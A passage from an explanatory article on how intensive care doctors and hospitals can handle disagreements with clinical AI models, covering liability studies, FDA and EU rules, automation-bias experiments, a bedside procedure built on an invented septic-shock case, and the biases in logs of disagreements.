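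The fluid model's recommendation could differ from the judgement of the septic woman's doctor in the same ways. The examples below assume that the model is the AI Clinician, and the doctor's views are invented.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What the doctor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The doctor has seen the ultrasound scan, and the model has not | Check that the scan is recent and was done well |
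| Weight of the evidence | Both use her raised lactate, but the doctor takes it as a sign that she needs fluid | Look for other signs that fluid would improve her circulation |
| Values | The model aims only at survival to 90 days, and the doctor also wants to spare her dialysis | Find out from her or her family what she would want |

Sorting disagreements this way helps the doctor decide what to look for. More data would not settle a disagreement about values, and asking the family would not show whether the heart is full. This sorting can be difficult when the model is unexplained, because a doctor who doesn't know whether it used the lactate can't tell a disagreement about evidence from one about how much weight to give it.

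Pozzi and colleagues also argue that the doctor doesn't always have to choose between the two plans. In their example, the doctor might settle on a short course of the blood thinner, which neither the doctor nor the system had originally proposed. They consider this decision better informed because it takes the system's advice into account. That may be true, but a compromise isn't automatically safer than the plans it combines. The same caution applies to the clinicians who followed only part of the AI Clinician's advice.

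The other suggestion is to suspend judgement and gather more evidence, which is sensible when there is time. But the woman is in septic shock, and she is being treated in some way even while her doctor thinks. If the doctor withholds the bolus until the disagreement is resolved, the patient in effect gets part of what the model recommended.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every kind of disagreement. They accept that deferring, overruling or asking a colleague may each be right in some situations. That is hard to deny, but a tired doctor at night may need a default. A hospital could adopt one and let doctors depart from it, as it does with treatment guidelines.

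### Which differences could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts that researchers could measure.

| Disputed point | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the model's advice is better than doctors' own choices | A randomised trial |
| Whether doctors know when to overrule it | A trial that compares always following the model with following it unless the doctor objects |
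| Whether second opinions are worth the delay | Random assignment of disagreements to a second doctor or to none |
| How many errors agreement hides | Outcomes for patients about whom doctor and model agreed |

Suppose a large trial found that 39% of patients with septic shock died when doctors always followed the fluid model, compared with 42% when doctors chose the doses themselves. Doctors in the second group would have had ultrasound scans, so the model's lack of scan data would no longer be a good general reason to reject its advice. Scans might still show that the advice was wrong for particular patients. A third group, in which doctors followed the model unless a scan contradicted it, could show whether these exceptions reduced or increased deaths.

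The ethical positions would still differ after that trial. For Bjerring and Busch, the doctor would now have a duty to follow the model unless something outweighed it. Durán and Jongsma would accept that the doctor could believe the advice, but would still expect the doctor to consider whether acting on it was right for this patient. If Kempt and Nagel's rule covered treatment, it would still require a second doctor, because the model's advice would still come without reasons.

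Kempt and Nagel anticipate the reply that a model's good record is itself a reason to follow it, and answer that a record is a general argument that does not apply to a specific disagreement. But doctors often justify treatment with general arguments. A doctor who gives small ventilator breaths to a patient with ARDS can say that such patients survived more often with small breaths in a trial, without showing that this patient will benefit. If that is an adequate reason for choosing a ventilator setting, it is hard to see why a similar reason would be inadequate for following a tested model's dose recommendation.

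As in the earlier comparison with drugs, the remaining difference is that doctors know roughly how large breaths cause harm, which helps them recognise exceptions, but they would have no such guide with an opaque model. A trial can estimate how many lives the model's advice saves, but whether a doctor may follow it also depends on how much it matters that someone can explain the decision for this patient, which no trial can answer.

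## What do the law and the patient require of the doctor?

Courts judge negligence by whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have, regardless of whether the doctor or the model was right. Regulators mostly set rules for the software, so few of their rules cover what a doctor should do when the model disagrees. Patients and families may also want reasons that no court or regulator would demand.

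### Who answers for harm?

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues must usually prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems. In the United States, lay jurors choose between experts hired by each side, while German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

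The *standard of care* is the level of care that the law requires. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that American law traditionally defined it by what doctors customarily do, but some jurisdictions now define it by what a reasonable doctor would do. In those jurisdictions, a doctor may therefore be liable for following a wrong recommendation that a reasonable doctor would have rejected, or for overriding a correct one that a reasonable doctor would have followed.

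Reasonable doctors give both fluid boluses and higher doses of vasopressor in septic shock. If the invented patient came to harm, her family would probably struggle to prove negligence just from the choice between them. They would have a stronger case if the doctor had followed a recommendation for an extreme dose, or had dismissed the model's advice without examining her.

Court rulings offer little guidance on AI recommendations that contradict a doctor's judgement. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. One reason is that most malpractice claims settle privately or take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In a summary of a talk at Columbia University (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price wrote that the law on such disagreements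 is not yet fully known, although existing doctrine offers some guidelines. It is also unclear how much liability would fall on the hospital or the developer.

Moral accountability is a separate question. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, start from the common view that people are accountable for what they control and understand. A doctor using the AI Clinician controls the final dose, but not how the system produced its advice. Habli and colleagues therefore argue that developers and safety engineers should share accountability.

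They also describe a dilemma in which the system adds little if doctors always form their own opinion, but doctors lose control and understanding if they accept its advice blindly. The first claim seems overstated, because a doctor with a firm opinion can still learn from a model that used something the doctor missed.

### What mock jurors decided

Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI system would increase their legal risk, because the law favours standard care. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with US adults and analysed responses from 1,356 of them. Each participant read one version of a case in which an AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor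 could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for court-appointed experts.

| Doctor's response to the AI | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the usual dose | Usual | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
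| Rejected the usual dose | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted the unusual dose | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the unusual dose | Usual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Tobia and colleagues treat the AI's advice as wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when the doctor rejected it. Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who overrode a correct recommendation of the usual dose. Overriding unusual advice did not clearly protect the doctor. In 2020, US adults rated the doctor who followed unusual advice that was wrong as somewhat more reasonable than the one who overrode unusual advice that was right. In the later samples, the two ratings were statistically equivalent, although the test could rule out only medium or large differences.

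In the US results, a dose scored 1.22 points higher in 2020 if the AI had recommended it and 0.68 points higher if it was the usual one. In the repeat, these differences fell to 0.42 and 0.29 points. The AI's recommendation had the larger effect both times.

These experiments are a limited guide to intensive care. Participants learned that the hospital used the system routinely, and those in the 2020 experiment also learned that it had regulatory approval. Jurors might be less forgiving of a doctor who followed a research system such as the AI Clinician. The participants also did not hear competing experts, and the case was not an emergency.

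### When the doctor dismisses a correct warning

Other researchers have studied warnings instead of treatment advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for the cancer case.

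| Lung cancer case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the cancer | 63.5% |
| AI found the cancer | 78.7% |

A radiologist who missed a cancer got almost no protection from the AI missing it too, and was judged more harshly if the AI had found it. In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 48.8% when they were also told that half of the AI's positive findings were false.

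The way the radiologist worked also mattered. In both versions of a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, a radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the result.

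The kidney model's 40% prediction could affect the invented patient's doctor in the same way. If the doctor left the antibiotic unchanged and she developed kidney injury, a jury would see a warning that the doctor had dismissed. But even if the model is perfectly calibrated, 60 of every 100 patients with that prediction never develop the injury. Their cases would not reach a court, so jurors would mostly see the warnings that came true.

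Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that the legal consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI push radiologists to agree with it, and that patients then bear the cost of extra tests. In intensive care, the same pressure could affect treatment. The woman's doctor might switch to the less effective antibiotic mainly to avoid being blamed for ignoring a warning.

### How fear of liability distorts the decision

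Tobia and colleagues divide a doctor's legal risk into two parts:

legal risk = probability of harm × probability of liability if harm occurs

A treatment can be better for patients but legally riskier for the doctor. The invented figures below use the death rates from the earlier imaginary trial of the fluid model. In this example, families win claims after 1% of deaths following customary treatment.

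| Per 100 patients | Customary treatment | Model's unusual advice |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 39 |
| Successful claims if juries favour custom (2% of deaths after unusual treatment) | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Successful claims if juries treat both alike (1%) | 0.42 | 0.39 |

If juries favoured custom, following the model would save three lives and nearly double the doctor's legal risk. The juror experiments suggest that the last row may be closer to the truth, but doctors act on the risk they perceive. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports that psychiatrists were wary of the legal risk of acting against an AI recommendation. Other doctors may worry more about departing from custom. Before the trial of small ventilator breaths, a doctor who used them on a model's advice would have helped the patient by departing from custom.

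Fear of a lawsuit should not influence the doctor's estimate of the woman's risk, because the chance of being sued does not affect her kidneys. Nor should it influence the treatment threshold, which depends on the benefits and harms to her. If the customary plan feels safer, the doctor should ask whether it is safer for the patient or only reduces the doctor's legal risk.

### What American regulators require

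In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some decision-support software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
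4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is its final guidance on these criteria. An unexplained model that fails the fourth criterion counts as a device and comes under FDA oversight, but doctors may still be able to use it.

Software can also meet the fourth criterion without showing every step of its calculation. In the version dated 29 January, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers identify the inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, describe the patients in the data, and flag missing inputs. In one of the agency's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram still fails the criterion, partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced its advice.

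The FDA regards software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device, however much the software discloses, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, as is a program that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate escalation of care. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant, if the software is for planning and meets the other conditions.

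The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". Its *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the revision moved this restriction from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach.

The FDA's examples of software that can fall outside device rules include a program that reads a daily blood panel and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. Of the woman's two models, the one that recommends a single plan for a patient in shock would almost certainly be a device. The kidney model is harder to classify because it predicts two days ahead. The FDA treats the prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device function, but gives no general cut-off. The kidney model would be a device anyway if it analysed continuous monitor readings.

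The guidance is non-binding and concerns software, so it doesn't settle whether her doctor should follow either model. But the FDA's point about time applies at the bedside too, because a doctor with minutes to decide can't examine how a model was tested. Somebody at the hospital has to do that beforehand.

### What European rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output and override it. A doctor could do all of this without being able to follow the model's calculation. Like the guidelines discussed earlier, the article doesn't specify when a doctor should override a system.

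Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include emergency triage but not treatment advice in general. The woman's family therefore probably couldn't use Article 86 to demand an explanation of her fluid dose.

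The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### Does the patient deserve reasons?

The American Medical Association's code of ethics gives patients the right to ask about their condition and treatment and to have their doctor answer. It also entitles them to guidance based on the doctor's own professional judgement.

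Some critics of unexplained models base their argument on these duties. Patients who understand a recommendation can more easily accept a hard diagnosis, choose a treatment that suits their priorities and persevere through side effects. A doctor who only passes on a model's output can't give patients that understanding, so the care is less effective and less respectful, even if the output is correct.

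These critics allow two exceptions. First, doctors may use a model to suggest something that they can then confirm for themselves, much as a writer uses a spellchecker. If the fluid model prompted the woman's doctor to repeat the ultrasound, and it showed that her heart was now well filled, the doctor could explain why she needed no more fluid. Second, doctors may use a model for patients who have little to lose. This exception fits the woman less well because, although she is gravely ill, accepted treatments may still save her.

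The main reply is that a tested benefit can matter more to a patient than knowing the reasons for a recommendation. If following the model prevented three deaths in every 100 patients, a patient's family could reasonably prefer that benefit to a full explanation.

The critics reject the earlier comparison with lithium, whose mechanism is uncertain. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows who took part in the trials and how they fared, and can say why it suits a particular patient. But if researchers had tested the fluid model on patients like this woman and found that more survived when doctors followed it, her doctor could tell the family that, and add that nobody yet knows why. This would explain the decision but not the model's calculation, which may be enough for many families.

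### Should the family hear about the disagreement?

In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist and an AI system disagreed about their risk, one putting it at 1–2% and the other at 5–15%. The higher estimate came with a recommendation for an immediate further scan, and the lower with a recommendation for a repeat scan in six months.

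| | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Chose what the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| AI agreed | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist advised more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist advised less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 47.9% |

Disagreement reduced confidence only when the radiologist advised less testing. Participants had no evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was more accurate, so they were responding to how cautious the advice was. People who generally prefer more medical care reacted most strongly. A family might similarly lose confidence in a doctor who judged the kidney risk to be lower than the model's estimate.

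Doctors should disclose a disagreement that affects the patient's own choice, even if some confidence is lost. If switching the antibiotic would lower the woman's risk of dialysis but treat her pneumonia less well, she or her family should hear both estimates of her kidney risk, anything the doctor has observed that may not be in the model's data, and how well the model has performed on similar patients.

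However, the doctor need not tell the family about a disagreement over one bolus. Intensive care doctors adjust fluids many times a day, and reporting every conflicting output would burden the family without giving them a meaningful choice. The doctor should still answer honestly if the family asks. Habli and colleagues argue that patients can reasonably want to know why a doctor followed a system that the doctor neither controls nor fully understands. Patients could just as reasonably ask why the doctor rejected its recommendation.

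### An opaque prediction of survival

Suppose the woman gets worse and her family is discussing whether to continue life support. A third model estimates that she has a 5% chance of surviving for 90 days, but her doctor would say 30%.

The difference between the two estimates may not matter. If she had said that she would want treatment for even a one-in-fifty chance of going home, and most survivors do go home, either estimate would justify continuing. If she had said that she would never want to live with severe brain damage, neither estimate is enough, because they cover only survival at 90 days, not her condition. The disagreement matters only if she would accept treatment for a 30% chance of survival but not for a 5% chance. An unexplained figure could then determine whether she lives, and her family could not question the reasoning behind it.

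The model's figure should not settle that decision by itself. Stopping life support can't be undone, and the patients whose outcomes produced the 5% figure may have died because their doctors stopped treatment. The doctor should still treat the figure as a reason to look again for signs of a poor outlook. If the doctor finds any, they can explain them to the family, who can then ask another doctor about them.

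If instead the doctor expected her to die and the model gave her a good chance, the prediction would be a reason to wait, because the family could still stop treatment later. The earlier case from Beijing shows that such a prediction can be right. But more days of intensive care may mean more suffering, and the doctor should tell the family that too.

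## What can the doctor and the hospital do about a disagreement?

A doctor who disagrees with a model's recommendation can work through a procedure that usually takes a few minutes. Researchers have tested some of its steps in experiments, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on a ward. Several steps depend on information that only the hospital can collect, and it has to do so before a disagreement arises.

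### A bedside procedure

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Record an estimate or plan before seeing the model's | Randomised experiments outside intensive care, with mixed results |
| 2. Check that the inputs are right and that the patient resembles those in the model's tests | Many known model failures, but no test of the check itself |
| 3. Ask what the model may have used that the doctor missed, and what the doctor knows that the model lacks | Theory and an experiment with radiologists, but untested as a bedside step |
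| 4. Decide whether the disagreement is about evidence, its weight or values | Untested |
| 5. Compare the harm of wrongly following the model with the harm of wrongly overruling it | Standard decision theory, but untested for disagreements with models |
| 6. If there is time, prefer a quick test or a treatment that is easy to undo | Standard decision theory, but untested for disagreements with models |
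| 7. Call a colleague if the stakes justify the delay | Doctors in simulations often asked for help, but nobody has shown that patients benefit |
| 8. Write down the decision and the reason | Untested |

If the patient is collapsing, the doctor should treat her first and go through the steps afterwards. If the recommendation is a harmless precaution, the fifth step may be enough to decide, because the doctor can just take it.

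In the second step, the doctor should check that the patient actually received the treatments listed in the record, and that the measurements are correct and recent. The third step is difficult with an unexplained model unless the hospital provides a list of the model's inputs. Without that list, the doctor can still consider whether a database would hold a particular fact. It would probably hold a blood result, but probably not what the doctor saw on a scan ten minutes ago.

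### Should the doctor or the model go first?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Half of them, chosen at random, gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and then answered again. The others saw the suggestion before their first answer, then reconsidered their answer with the suggestion hidden. Each doctor judged 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two or three of them.

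The final accuracy of the two groups differed by only about two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. But more doctors were "deferential" when the AI went first, meaning they gave correct answers only where the AI was also correct. Among doctors who saw explanations written by a language model, the deferential share rose by 19 percentage points. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu called the effect a form of automation bias.

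This measure of deference is crude. Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right for about one image in nine. At that rate, roughly three-quarters of the doctors would have missed every image that the AI got wrong, and so counted as deferential, even if they had ignored the AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about intensive care doctors, who start with much better judgement about their own patients. However, the doctors' low accuracy doesn't explain why deference was more common when the AI went first.

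*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed cases with a language model adapted for collaboration. Those who used it as a first opinion scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. These results favour consulting the model first, but the difference between the two orders could be due to chance (P = 0.22).

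There is little evidence that recording an estimate before seeing the model's recommendation makes the doctor's final decision more accurate. The stronger reason to do it is that the hospital can't otherwise tell whether the doctor and the model reached the same conclusion separately, or how often each was right when they differed. It also takes only a few seconds. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a related proposal in which users commit to a diagnosis before the AI suggests conditions they may have overlooked.

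A doctor's opinion can also influence a language model's recommendation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions for a workflow in which the model analyses the case on its own unless the clinician chooses to share an assessment first. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should therefore enter the facts of the case and leave out the diagnosis they favour.

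### Making doctors think before they accept advice

Asking for an estimate first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design feature that makes people think before they accept an output. Other examples are a short delay and a question the user must answer. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, cite research in which such features reduced automation bias, and note that they may increase mental effort. Réa-Neto and Vieira also cite evidence from laboratories and classrooms that these features reduce over-reliance, but don't present it as proof of clinical benefit.

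Fregosi and colleagues propose showing the doctor two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, so the doctor has to judge between them. They were still collecting data when they described this design, so nobody can yet say whether it improves decisions.

A recent experiment in critical care suggests that making doctors do more of the reasoning doesn't always help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care doctors read descriptions of complicated sepsis cases and chose from 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment for each one. A panel of five specialists, who did not see the model's advice, had rated every combination from most likely to harm the patient to most likely to help. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if no other option had a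 higher rating.

The model found the 100 past cases most similar to the patient's and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. The doctors saw that recommendation, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. The researchers expected that doctors would reconsider their plans if they saw the options to avoid.

| Advice shown | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
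|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice, but a single recommendation worked significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Some doctors were frustrated when opposing options had similar confidence, and many would have preferred to be told what to do. Interpreting the lists may have taken attention away from the patient.

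Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than if they had always followed it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that contrary advice prompted doctors to reassess the patient, and a few doctors wrote that it had. If so, even a wrong recommendation can be useful.

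The evidence for this explanation is weak. There were only six cases, and in those with poor advice the panel's preferred treatment may have been close to the model's. Any move to a neighbouring option would then have scored well, whatever the doctor's reasoning. The panel could also have been wrong about which treatment was best. The result is a reason to reassess a patient when a model disagrees, but not to settle on a treatment between the doctor's plan and the model's.

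### The invented patient when a bedside fact defeats the advice

Suppose the doctor, before opening the model's screen, writes down a plan to give the woman in septic shock half a litre of fluid and leave her vasopressor unchanged. The model recommends giving no more fluid and raising the vasopressor dose.

The doctor checks the inputs. The blood pressure sensor is at the right height and the lactate result is recent. But the record lists a litre of fluid as given an hour ago, and the nurse finds the bag still full because someone left a clamp closed. The model's advice was therefore based on a litre of fluid that the patient has not received.

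The disagreement is about evidence, so the doctor can try to end it by correcting the record and running the model again. If the model now recommends fluid, the disagreement is over. If it still recommends none, the doctor still has an ultrasound scan, missing from the model's data, that shows a poorly filled heart. Réa-Neto and Vieira caution that a patient may respond to fluid and still be harmed by it, so the scan supports giving the bolus but doesn't prove that it will help.

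The doctor therefore gives 250 millilitres, checks whether her circulation has improved, and decides whether to give the rest. The doctor does not need to wait for a colleague's opinion before treating her, because the doctor has a specific reason to reject the advice and is giving the fluid in small steps. The doctor notes that the recorded litre had not been given and that the scan showed a poorly filled heart.

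### The same patient when the doctor has only unease

Now suppose that all the inputs are correct and nobody has scanned her heart. The doctor is uneasy about withholding fluid from a woman in shock but can't name anything the model lacks, since her raised lactate and low blood pressure are both in its data. This looks like a disagreement about how much weight to give the same evidence.

The doctor's unease may come from a real clue that they have noticed but can't yet put into words, or it may come from habit. The doctor can't tell which by thinking harder, but a test might help.

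Neither possible mistake is clearly worse for her. The trials described earlier found similar death rates with more and less fluid, and nobody has tested the model in a trial. But a vasopressor is easier to undo than extra fluid. Norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, wears off within minutes when the doctor lowers the dose, whereas fluid is slow to remove, especially if her kidneys are failing.

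The doctor could therefore raise the vasopressor slightly to maintain her blood pressure while scanning her heart and testing whether raising her legs improves her circulation. A higher dose has risks, such as an irregular heartbeat, so the doctor should use the smallest increase that works. The doctor would be following half of the model's advice for about ten minutes, and only because that half is easy to reverse.

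If her circulation improves when the doctor raises her legs, that finding supports the bolus, and the doctor can give it in small amounts. If it doesn't improve, the doctor should withhold the fluid, and the model's advice will have led to a better decision even if it was right by luck.

If the tests are unavailable or unclear, the doctor should call a colleague and describe the patient before mentioning either plan, because hearing the plans first may draw the colleague towards one of them. If nobody is free, a small bolus is still defensible, because it is accepted treatment and the model has no proven record. The doctor should write "unease, no specific reason" in the notes, since an honest entry is more useful to the hospital than a reason invented afterwards.

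### A 2026 framework for intensive care

Réa-Neto and Vieira propose a broader framework that combines clinical reasoning, knowledge of how disease affects the body, and AI. They wrote many of its nine bedside principles with language models in mind, but several also apply to other models. They say the doctor should form an independent view before a high-risk decision, ask about missing data and uncertainty, and check treatment advice against reliable sources. When doctor and model disagree, the doctor decides, records the disagreement, and discusses it with the team if the stakes are high.

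In one example, a 74-year-old woman on a ventilator has a falling oxygen level. Her doctors suspect a clot in the lung, and an AI tool suggests two rarer causes, air or tumour fragments in the lung's blood vessels. The suggestions prompt the team to look for signs of each in the information it already has, without any risky new test. The team finds none and treats her for a clot.

The doctors in this example also record that the AI's agreement about the clot is not independent confirmation, because they and the AI used the same information.

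Réa-Neto and Vieira's principle that doctors should reject a "mechanistically implausible" output goes too far for treatment advice. Before the trials that overturned accepted treatments, doctors following it could have rejected advice that would have saved lives.

The framework is a proposal based on a selective literature review, and its authors say that researchers still need to test whether it improves safety or outcomes. They also suggest that doctors pause at critical moments to ask whether the diagnosis still fits, but no controlled trial has shown that such pauses improve diagnosis.

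### What the hospital must find out beforehand

A doctor at the bedside can't establish how accurate a model is. Réa-Neto and Vieira recommend that hospitals validate each tool on their own patients and check its calibration before anyone uses it. Hospitals should then track its performance over time and after each update. Validation results apply only to the version tested, so the screen should show which version is running. A hospital can test a tool first on past records and then in shadow mode, where the tool runs but doctors don't see its output.

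A hospital should report a model's results for complicated patients separately, as well as the average for the whole unit, because a model may do worst where doctors most want help. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues used off-policy evaluation, which has the weaknesses described earlier, to compare their model's recommendations with doctors' treatment of 6,928 patients. The recommendations had the higher estimated value overall, but their advantage shrank significantly, and may have reversed, in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those for whom the model rated very different treatments as plausible.

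Severity alone did not identify these cases. The model's estimated advantage was about the same for patients with high organ failure scores as for other patients. A hospital that issued warnings only for the sickest patients could therefore miss the complicated cases where the advice was least reliable.

For predictions, the screen should also show how many similar local patients the figure is based on and the range of risks compatible with their outcomes. The hospital should calculate that range from those outcomes rather than rely on a language model's stated confidence, which, as Réa-Neto and Vieira note, is not reliably calibrated.

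The doctor also needs a warning when a patient is unlike those in the training data. The hospital must either show the prediction with a warning or hide it. Hiding unreliable predictions, called *selective prediction*, seems safer because doctors can't follow advice they don't see.

### When the model stays silent

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of hiding some of an AI model's predictions from clinicians. The 259 participants, most of whom worked in hospital medicine, saw cases of respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged their first three cases without AI. For the next six, a random half saw all the model's predictions. For the others, the system hid some predictions and showed a message in their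 place saying that the model deferred to the clinician.

The results below are for conditions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated when not needed | Not treated when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra needless treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Before they could continue, clinicians had to confirm they understood that a hidden prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Many may still have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient did not have it, or focused on the conditions whose predictions they could see.

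Missed treatment rose by two percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 points among those who had not. Experience with the tools may help, but the experienced group also included more doctors and older people, and the researchers did not plan the study to compare these groups.

Real systems would probably do worse. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A hospital's software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more correct ones.

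If the kidney model showed nothing for the invented patient, her doctor might wrongly feel reassured and keep her on the antibiotic that could damage her kidneys. A message such as "kidney risk not assessed, make your own estimate" might prevent this, especially if the doctor had to enter the estimate. Nobody has tested this wording, and the original message also told clinicians to decide for themselves, so the hospital should try the new one in a simulation first.

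### What a log of disagreements should contain

Each entry in a log of disagreements should include the doctor's first estimate or plan, the model's output and version, the final decision and the reason for it, and what happened to the patient. The hospital should also record a sample of cases in which the doctor and the model agreed, because both can be wrong.

The log would be more useful if doctors chose their reason for disagreeing from standard categories, such as faulty input, an unfamiliar type of patient, a bedside finding, the patient's wishes, or unease without a specific reason. With enough entries about predictions, the hospital could see whether doctors who cite a bedside finding are right more often than those who cite unease.

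A hospital needs time to learn whether the model or its doctors are usually right when they disagree. If the model was right in 30 of the first 50 disagreements, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 74%. That range includes 50%, so the hospital could not yet tell which was usually right. Dividing the 50 cases by the reason for the disagreement would leave even fewer in each group.

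### Why the log is biased

Even a large log can mislead, because the hospital sees only the outcome under the treatment each patient received. This is a problem even for predictions. Suppose the kidney model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of injury on their present antibiotic. Doctors switch the antibiotic for 50 of them, which halves their risk to 20%. Injury then develops in 20 of the 50 patients who stayed on the drug and 10 of the 50 who switched. The log shows 30 injuries instead of 40, so a correct model looks too pessimistic.

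The bias is worse for treatment recommendations, because doctors choose when to follow them. The invented figures below cover 400 disagreements about treatment in which following the model raises the risk of death by four percentage points. Doctors mostly keep to their own plan for the sicker patients and follow the model for the others.

| | Followed the model | Kept the doctor's plan |
|---|---|---|
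| Sicker patients | 27 of 50 died (54%) | 75 of 150 died (50%) |
| Less sick patients | 36 of 150 died (24%) | 10 of 50 died (20%) |
| All patients in the log | 63 of 200 died (31.5%) | 85 of 200 died (42.5%) |
| If chance had decided | 78 of 200 died (39%) | 70 of 200 died (35%) |

In the log, the model's advice appears to prevent 11 deaths per 100 patients, but it actually causes four. If doctors had followed the model mainly for the sicker patients, the advice would have looked more dangerous than it is.

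The hospital could correct the error in this example by comparing patients who were equally ill. It couldn't adjust for something the doctor noticed but never recorded, such as the patient's colour or a scan finding. Asking doctors to write down their reasons captures some of these facts. But a doctor who overrules the model because they feel uneasy may be responding to a real difference between patients that no one can adjust for.

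### Letting chance decide between two accepted treatments

Hospitals can remove this bias by randomising treatment in some of the disagreements. When the model and the doctor recommend different treatments and the doctor considers both acceptable, a computer picks one at random. A doctor who has a specific reason to prefer one treatment can decline, and records the reason. Both treatments are within ordinary practice, so patients face only risks they might have faced with another doctor. The hospital would still need ethical approval, a lawful way to enrol patients too ill to consent, and an independent committee that could stop the trial.

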